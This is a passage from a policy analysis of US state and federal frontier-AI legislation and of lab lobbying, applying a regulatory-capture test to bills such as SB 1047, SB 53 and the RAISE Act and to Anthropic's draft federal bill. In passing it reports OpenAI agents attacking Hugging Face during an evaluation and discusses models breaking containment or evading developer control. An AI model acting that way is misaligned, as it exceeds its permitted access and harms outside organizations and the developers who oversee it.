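Anthropic also pointed out practical mistakes in the bill. The original version required developers to specify their tests before they started training, although training can take months and the tests may change in that time. The amended bill required the details only before release. Supporters of lab involvement expect it to produce corrections like this.

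Anthropic's request to abolish the Frontier Model Division was different because it concerned how much power officials should have, a question in which a lab has no special expertise. Anthropic reasonably worried that the division would lack firsthand experience of building frontier models and might be swayed by a political agenda.

Wiener's statement is unusually clear evidence that a company influenced the text. He said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

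Later in August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain. It said it could probably manage the compliance burden, even though the bill still required outside audits.

### The remaining opposition and the veto

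Other companies still opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks but suggested no changes to the wording. Its argument for federal regulation would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk, including several that it later supported.

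Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about SB 1047, The Markup (2024) reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). In a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but said "substantial problems" remained. Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation also opposed the bill.

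Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, including *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, give the votes as 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. Although he vetoed the bill, he disagreed with people who thought California should leave national security risks alone, which had been OpenAI's main argument against it. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well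 be warranted".

In his veto message, Newsom first objected that the bill didn't cover smaller models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on training compute and puts its heaviest duties only on the largest developers. The reasons he gave for the veto therefore can't fully explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. He may have minded the thresholds less once the duties were lighter. Pressure from companies and members of Congress may also have affected the veto, though he didn't mention it in the message.

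### What SB 53 kept and dropped

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and independent checks on companies' claims. SB 53 followed the first two recommendations. On the third, legislators briefly added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it. According to CSIS, the signed law only requires developers to disclose whether they used one.

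Legislators also dropped a clause that would have required the attorney general to propose a solution to the legislature if he found that smaller developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS thinks this clause could have eased Newsom's concern about small but dangerous models. The state's annual review of the law's definitions partly serves the same purpose.

SB 53 also left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties for cloud companies. The new law omitted almost everything that Anthropic had wanted removed from SB 1047 in 2024, including the two items that legislators had refused to remove then. But it did not include the liability rule that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

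This omission matters because Anthropic had warned Newsom in August 2024 that if a law required only transparency, developers could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. The company listed stronger incentives as one of three essential elements of any law. SB 53 can punish a developer for breaking its own promises, but this does little to constrain a developer that promises little. Anthropic endorsed the law anyway. Its earlier request for liability makes it unlikely that the company shaped the bill purely to suit itself. But its endorsement also shows that a lab may support a law that lacks something the lab considers essential.

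Leading labs were already familiar with most of SB 53's duties. Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that the law formalized "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". The company already had a safety policy and released detailed reports with its new models. It argued that the law would still be useful because companies could no longer quietly abandon these commitments under competitive pressure.

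The law should have a larger effect on companies that did less safety work before it. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. "Industry practice" here therefore refers to what the more careful labs do.

OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California consider a developer compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (Lehane, 2025), as PYMNTS reported. SB 53 doesn't contain that general exemption.

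### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. CSIS describes how the final law differs from earlier versions.

| | Earlier versions | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and of some cheaper models distilled from larger ones | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that have over $500 million in revenue |
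| Releasing a high-risk model | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Outside evaluation | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision |
| Deaths that count as a catastrophe | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Loss of control | Not covered | Covered |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent threat to life |

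The bill that passed in June still banned the release of high-risk models, so that ban was dropped in the later negotiations with Governor Hochul. CSIS doesn't date all the other changes, and legislators may have made some of them before the vote, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to the governor.

Some of the changes strengthened the act. More incidents count as catastrophic because the final law lowers the death toll required and includes loss of control. The dropped rule on distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones, would have been easy to get around anyway, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. But the final law has no better way to cover such models.

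Once California had settled on a less controversial law, New York quickly moved towards the same text, which CSIS suspects was a "lock-in effect". Hochul could have had good reasons to want this, since similar laws in two large states are easier for companies to obey and harder for Congress to ignore.

*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also lobbying states for AI safety laws "that the industry can live with". The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the effort had already succeeded in California and New York. As a lobbyist, Lehane has reason to exaggerate his success, and his claim doesn't identify a clause that changed because of him.

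New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though Anthropic had said it was more likely to distract a company during an incident than to help. If developers meet the deadline without serious problems, California will have less reason to allow 15 days.

### Two Illinois bills

In 2026, Illinois considered SB 3444, which would have shielded AI developers from some liability. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Another bill, SB 315, became law. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo annual outside audits.

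OpenAI's June blueprint, which rejected "blanket safe harbors", was a clear change of emphasis after its support for SB 3444.

Both companies testified for SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard based on the California and New York laws. The bill's audits went beyond that standard, but OpenAI accepted them. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that this pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin, who was by then at the advocacy group Encode and often at odds with the company.

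The law's revenue threshold exempts small firms from the audits. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, nevertheless called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers.

The trade group Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and Apple, made the better objection that companies would have to open sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". Anthropic had raised a similar problem with SB 1047. An auditor without clear standards may check paperwork and miss serious dangers. Illinois chose to start the audits despite the group's objection.

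Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said leading developers already did the kind of safety testing the law requires, according to SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*. He valued the law as a baseline for every leading developer. If he is right, Illinois strengthened the legal requirements more than it changed the leading labs' behavior. However, a company that tests voluntarily can stop when a release is urgent, and from January 2027 it will face penalties in Illinois if it does.

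### Massachusetts and the limits of OpenAI's support

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed AI safeguards as part of a large economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The Senate's proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. An earlier Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, had left outside evaluation optional.

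Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over Massachusetts's proposed AI safety rules (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules*, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, described the proposal as an attempt to set the strictest state safeguards in the country. It resembled Anthropic's June framework but had a tighter schedule.

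OpenAI had explained its general position a week before the Senate vote, when Lehane urged states to copy the shared elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and avoid "policy creep". He thought federal experts should handle highly technical reviews because they have classified information and more resources. That is a good argument against asking a small state agency to test frontier models, but it applies less well to Massachusetts, where private evaluators would do the work.

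Senator Barry Finegold, who led work on the Massachusetts bill, agreed that AI regulation should be a federal priority. At an Axios event in the fall, he said states should step in with safeguards while still supporting innovation (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Anthropic's logo appeared on the backdrop. A legislator who wants stricter rules can also have a lab as an ally, though the company's presence doesn't show that it wrote any of the bill.

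In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for monitoring of models "under training or evaluation" for attempts to bypass another organization's security. The Hugging Face attack had begun during an evaluation, so the change would address a weakness that the attack had exposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted that OpenAI had earlier opposed the law.

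An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that preventing a catastrophe was only part of OpenAI's motive. The new monitoring duty could cost smaller competitors more relative to their size, but only if California applied it to companies below the law's revenue threshold.

In September, OpenAI endorsed the California bills SB 813 and AB 1405. Reuters reports that it also endorsed AB 1864, on screening against AI-enabled biological threats, and SB 1119, on protecting children who use chatbots. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same week, so the public endorsement came too late to affect their wording. OpenAI may have had more influence on Adam's Law, a California chatbot law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company negotiated over that law.

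### Stricter bills failed and familiar ones passed

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, an international set of voluntary commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the strictest state proposals had "failed to gain traction", while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Over time, the bills moved from requiring particular safeguards towards requiring disclosure.

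Six bills are a small sample, and legislators in California, New York and Massachusetts borrowed from one another. The pattern is also less consistent than the summary suggests, because Illinois enacted a stricter law than California's within a year, and the Massachusetts Senate approved its evaluation proposal after the comparison ended in June 2026.

Critics of the labs can read the pattern as regulatory capture, since companies fought the strongest clauses, legislators removed them, and the provisions that survived mostly required what the better labs already did. CSIS attributes the loss of provisions such as New York's release ban partly to industry opposition. It calls the measures that won broad acceptance a minimum common denominator and doubts they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. It also points out that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to withhold Mythos from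 the public, as the company chose to do in April 2026.

Defenders of the laws can call the same history a workable compromise. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it protected nobody, while SB 53 is in force. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, so it is a poor baseline for measuring what the public lost. Once California had a modest law, Illinois could build on it by adding audits. Legislators also soften controversial bills on other subjects to win votes and a governor's signature.

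### Applying the capture test

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test requires a stated public interest. For these laws, we can take that interest to be reducing catastrophic risk at a reasonable cost, with independent checks on companies' claims. The experts Newsom commissioned recommended such checks, so this standard doesn't depend only on the labs' critics.

The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 are the best-documented case of influence, but they fall short of complete regulatory capture. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement before harm occurs, and Wiener acknowledged responding to its concerns. Whether this moved the bill away from the public interest depends on whether officials could have set sensible standards in 2024. Anthropic's difficulty in applying its own policy suggests that they would have struggled. The amendments also never became law.

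Newsom's veto changed the outcome, and OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce had wanted the bill stopped. But Anthropic leaned towards supporting it by then, prominent Democrats had also opposed it, and Newsom's reasons differed from OpenAI's. So the third part of the test, that industry caused the shift, remains unproven.

The removal of SB 53's evaluator requirement comes closer to capture. It moved the bill away from what the governor's own experts had recommended. CSIS says such clauses are fragile when industry opposes them, but it doesn't identify who asked for the removal or why. Legislators might have worried that there were too few qualified evaluators. If companies did cause the removal, it would be weak capture, since the rest of the law still helps the public.

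It is harder to judge whether New York should have dropped its release ban. The ban would have let the state stop a dangerous model, but experts disagreed about how to measure the danger, and a developer could have broken the law through an honest misjudgment. The loss of whistleblower protections is more difficult to justify on technical grounds, since CSIS considers them cheap and effective and California had already adopted them. But legislators may have thought general employment law was enough, and there is no public evidence that a lab requested the deletion.

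Illinois fails the second part of the test because its law became stricter than the ones it copied. A critic could still argue that OpenAI was using a common standard to prevent states from going further, and Lehane's warning about policy creep supports this. Massachusetts offers a clearer test. Dropping the requirement for evaluations every four months would be a reasonable compromise if legislators did so after hearing evidence that no qualified evaluators could do the work. The case for capture would be much stronger if they dropped it merely because OpenAI and Google object, while another leading lab is prepared to accept it.

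## What happened when a lab drafted a federal bill

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices its draft of a federal law on frontier AI. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, and the company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Outsiders seldom see the statutory wording a lab wants. Here they could also compare it with the framework Anthropic had published in June and with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House.

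### How the draft would stop a dangerous model

Under the draft, frontier developers would write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes. Most of the argument since has concerned the procedure for blocking a model:

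1. Outside evaluators register with the Commerce Department. A lab may pay its evaluator, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. The evaluator periodically examines the lab and its frontier models.
3. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
4. The department can't halt the model itself. It has to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
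5. A judge can then order the lab to suspend the model.

The judge could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model.

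The department would face a demanding standard in court. Hashim reports that it would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone. He added that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

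An evaluator might find, in the first week of a month-long review, that a model gives serious help with making a pathogen. If the 72 hours run from the end of the assessment, as CNA reports, the evaluator could wait three more weeks before telling anyone in government. Officials would then have to build their own case about a model that perhaps only the evaluator had examined. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the evaluator decides the danger is imminent, and the Secretary of Commerce can issue a temporary order without asking a court first.

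The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, where they define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report on. In Anthropic's draft they limit when the government may step in, and the danger must also be imminent. A company loses little if its safety plan concentrates on disasters of that size, but an official who expects a model to kill 40 people would have no power under the draft to stop it. Mother Jones made a similar objection and noted that the draft's three listed sources of risk leave out other harms, such as fraud.

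### What changed between June and October

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework. On several points it was weaker.

| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing | Evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Who pays evaluators | Possibly government or a pooled industry fund | The lab may pay directly |
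| Ground for blocking a model | Any of four failings, including a "significant risk" of catastrophe despite safeguards | Only a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold |
| Who can block it | An agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | Only a court |
| Internal use | No explicit power to suspend it | A court can suspend it |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews coverage every year and may write rules | Almost no power to write rules |
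| State law | Overridden only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

In June Anthropic had already listed court enforcement among several ways to keep an agency from abusing its power. It had suggested that in cases of imminent catastrophe the government could impose temporary restrictions, which would lapse if a court didn't uphold them, or that the lawsuit could be put on a fast track. The October draft made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all, rather than a reason to move faster, so the government would lose its power to block models over serious dangers that were further off.

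The draft and the June framework differ less on evaluators than some critics implied, because the framework was tentative too. It proposed "exploring" a licensing system and allowed an agency to judge evaluators' qualifications case by case. However, it also let the agency act when an evaluator was unqualified, had too large a stake in the outcome or had too little access. Under the draft, a poor evaluation would not be a reason to hold a model back.

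Anthropic had said in June that federal law should override state AI laws only if the federal regime was strong, and the draft doesn't meet that condition. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Bores argued that the bill was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it shouldn't override any state law. He is right about the condition. The draft would override state laws on subjects fairly close to those the framework had mentioned, but it doesn't include the strong federal regime.

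The draft also goes further than the framework by barring state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the draft preserves the states' common law on liability, which lets victims sue for compensation. But victims would get that compensation only after the harm, which a court order could prevent. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards, and a clause like this one might prevent such an order. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

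### What the critics attacked and what they praised

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was the friendliest of the safety-minded critics. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic deserved some credit, since other frontier labs hadn't done as much. But he found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He thought a new bill ought to go further than the FRONTIER Act, because political momentum had moved towards safety since July.

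Bullock was harsher about the lack of licensing for evaluators. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete for the labs' business by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A California Senate committee had the same worry about SB 813, and the FRONTIER Act's licensing system is meant to prevent such competition.

Hashim called the draft's rigidity "indefensible" for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe enough. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. The choice is surprising given the trouble Anthropic had with the fixed thresholds in its own safety policy.

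Mowshowitz objected to the timing. He thought Anthropic was trying to use the last months of a Republican Congress to override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement.

*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, criticized the draft from the other direction, saying its lower threshold for frontier systems could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. If the draft kept the June framework's additional test for revenue or research spending, very few startups would have to comply.

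The critics also liked parts of the draft. Bullock said that it improved on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information, though he thought the access clause had constitutional problems. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that break containment and automated AI research. Mowshowitz welcomed the power to halt a lab's internal use of a model, which was absent from the June framework but already in the FRONTIER Act.

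Most of these improvements concern matters a lab knows from experience, such as what an auditor needs to see or how a model might get out of a test environment. The clauses that angered people concern how much power officials and states should have over the labs, where Anthropic has a large stake and no special expertise. Its 2024 requests on SB 1047 were a similar mix of useful corrections and limits on the regulator. A legislator could reasonably take a lab's advice on the practical matters and get advice on government power from someone else.

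### The company's defence

On October 16 the spokesperson called the contents of the bill "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Two days later Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the bill as language for discussion and agreed that parts could be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Cimino admitted the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

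Cimino said the revision would match the June framework more closely and make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. Legislators can judge what will win votes at least as well as a lab can.

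Cimino said the blocking power was meant to let a court act quickly in an emergency, as courts do with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar mustn't be so high that officials never use the power. Mowshowitz answered that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, and that even workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. Anthropic's own comparison therefore supports a faster procedure, in which the judge could block a model for a few days and hear the lab's objections afterwards.

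Anthropic's fear of abuse has some basis, since the government had frozen its best models in June. Bullock acknowledged that the powers the draft weakened are the easiest for a hostile president to misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the draft on this ground in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, arguing that officials with wide discretion could censor companies whose models produce content they dislike. It wants a clear numerical threshold and a hearing before a judge, but concedes that the right number is debatable.

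These are good arguments for involving a court, but they don't justify everything in the draft. A judge can protect a lab from a vindictive official and still weigh the danger to the public against the cost to the company. The judge can also take into account the expertise of an evaluator the lab hired. The FRONTIER Act guards against abuse in other ways, with time limits and a right to a hearing.

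It is also unclear how much protection Anthropic would have gained. Cimino said the procedure wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The June freeze was an export-control order, so if he is right, officials could issue another one, and the ban on other agencies suspending a model would mostly restrain authorities that hadn't caused the freeze.

Cimino defended the damage threshold by noting that it came from California law, but said it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz thought the attack on Hugging Face exposed a flaw in the threshold, because an incident that killed nobody and cost less than $1 billion wouldn't trigger anything. This objection is fair when applied to blocking a model, although a model can pose a risk of that size before it has done any damage. It seems mistaken about reporting, since Cimino said the draft requires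 labs to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

### What has happened since

Anthropic had not published a revised bill by early December, and no member of Congress had publicly sponsored the October text. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), published by the law firm Baker Botts on November 5, still described that text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

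Amodei's essay of November 30 is the nearest thing to a revision. Common Dreams quotes his description of it as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so it contains principles and not statutory wording. It appeared after the Democrats had won both chambers. On the points that critics had attacked, the company's position was now much stricter:

- **Evaluators.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The October draft had no licensing.
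- **Blocking.** The government could stop a lab from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without matching progress on safety. This doesn't appear to depend on an imminent catastrophe.
- **State law.** Federal law would set a minimum, and states could adopt stricter rules. Even the June framework had allowed Congress to override state law under some conditions.

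Amodei added the waiting period before a new model can help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the rule to a "control rod" in a reactor. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on itself, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The trial may show whether such a pause is workable, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the proposed length, so it won't show how burdensome the full rule would be.

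The criticism probably contributed to the change on state law, since Cimino promised within two days of publication to revise that part. The critics' influence on the other changes is less clear. The election had made a weak bill less likely to pass, and Cimino had said in October that the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's ideas on pacing into policy. The June principles didn't carry over very well into the bill Anthropic drafted, and nobody can check whether the November principles will carry over until Anthropic puts them into a bill too.

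### Whether this was regulatory capture

Carpenter and Moss's test first requires a stated public interest. The June framework can supply much of it, because Anthropic wrote down what it thought a good law should contain before it had to bargain with anyone. A critic who measures the draft against that document is using Anthropic's own standard rather than a rival's. By this standard, the October draft moved away from the public interest on preemption and the grounds for blocking a model, but towards it in its power over internal use.

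The test also requires a change in policy, but Congress didn't enact the draft or even introduce it. Only a company's request changed, so the episode is an attempt at influence and can't be a case of capture, however one judges the text.

The draft is evidence of what a lab asks for in private. In June, Anthropic had said publicly that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. In the autumn, it offered legislators a bill that would have taken away some of that authority in return for a weaker law. The draft alone isn't enough to determine why, because careless wording, a guess about what Republicans would accept, or a wish to protect the business would each have produced similar clauses. Cimino's explanation covers only the first two.

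This evidence is also a weak basis for comparing Anthropic with its competitors, because OpenAI and Google may have sent legislators draft wording that no journalist has obtained. If officials and critics punish only the lab whose draft becomes public, the others will learn to avoid putting their requests in writing.

If Congress passed a similar law, the third part of the test, whether industry caused the change, would be unusually easy to investigate. A clause overriding state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting would prove little, because the idea could have come from the FRONTIER Act, which came first. It would be better evidence if the law told judges to decide without deference, required them to consider the same one-sided list of harms, or barred state courts from suspending a model. If the law did any of these things, its sponsors should have to explain where they got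 the provision and why they preferred it to the FRONTIER Act's version.

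## Who has leverage in voluntary agreements

Labs and the executive branch can make rules for AI by agreement, without a legislature. A lab has leverage because it can refuse, and officials often can't examine an unreleased model without the lab's consent. The government has leverage through its other powers over the company, such as export controls and federal contracts.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

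In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks and to protect unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year, and none of the companies faced a penalty for breaking a promise.

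Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero, so outsiders couldn't tell whether those 11 had kept their promise. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security was bad, because it may have had good reason to keep its defenses private.

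At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, some of them from the first group, made more specific promises to governments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

The deadline made this promise easier to check, and several companies missed it. The vaguer commitments led to disputes. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report weeks later, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them. Both sides could claim to be right because the companies had promised transparency without agreeing on how soon after a release they had to provide it.

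The Seoul promises had some effect, since California and New York later required large developers to have safety frameworks. Until a legislature does that, a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Governments can reverse their policies just as easily. An order Biden issued in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

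### What the testing agreements provide

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test models under agreements with the labs, often before release and with some safeguards removed. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic went further and offered the US government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for the tests.

Outsiders learn some of the results. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But no statute specifies what CAISI must publish. A lab may announce the findings itself, though it has much less reason to do so when they are unfavorable. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

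Neither institute can order a lab to fix a model or delay its release after a bad result. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of those controls, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI is responsible for the department's assessment work (S&P Global, 2026). A lab that shares a model with CAISI is therefore showing it to a department that may be able to restrict it.

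A good test result doesn't guarantee that the government won't restrict a model. Anthropic had the US government, the British institute and several private organizations try to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The Commerce Department restricted the model three days after the launch.

### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the process with developers:

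1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark.
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select the partners that get early access.

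The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than that, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would escape this review if it were mediocre at hacking.

Officials can't treat the order's section on frontier models as authority for a licensing requirement, but another clause preserves the powers federal departments already have by law, including export controls. A White House official later told Axios that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the text is narrower than that.

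An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Consultant Craig McDonogh, cited in PPC Land (2026), said that Trump had planned to sign that version in late May but delayed after industry and his former AI adviser, David Sacks, objected. Defense One's headline, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), also suggests that the changes favored industry.

If the public interest is to find dangerous abilities before a model spreads, the shorter review could count as a shift towards industry, which is the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The evidence about what caused the change is thin. It rests largely on one consultant's account, and Semafor reported that the proposal also met resistance inside the administration. It is also unclear whether tests of hacking ability need 90 days.

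The labs also had a part in the order. Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies as they developed the approach. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the result an important step.

OpenAI would still have preferred a civilian evaluator. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the order "gets the balance right", but reports that his lobbyist Chris Lehane wanted Trump to give the evaluations to CAISI. Lehane said CAISI had the necessary testing expertise and already had a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that labs wouldn't know when a model crossed the NSA's threshold.

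The second complaint is reasonable, though the order lets a developer ask officials whether a model under development is covered. The first is harder to assess because a civilian agency can be more open about its methods, but the NSA probably knows more about real cyberattacks. OpenAI's preference also suits its interests, because under its June blueprint CAISI could not block a release.

By September the government had a framework but hadn't published it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it, except for anything that had to stay secret. The signatories, who include Public Citizen, the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity, disagree about much else in AI policy. A startup can hardly prepare for a review if it isn't allowed to read the requirements, and the signatories argued that sharing the framework only with the largest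 companies would put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could enable regulatory capture.

### How Commerce took two models offline

Trump signed an order that was not to be interpreted as a licensing scheme. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
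| June 12 | Commerce requires a license before any foreign national can use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 for vetted partners only |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

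The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to shut out Americans as well.

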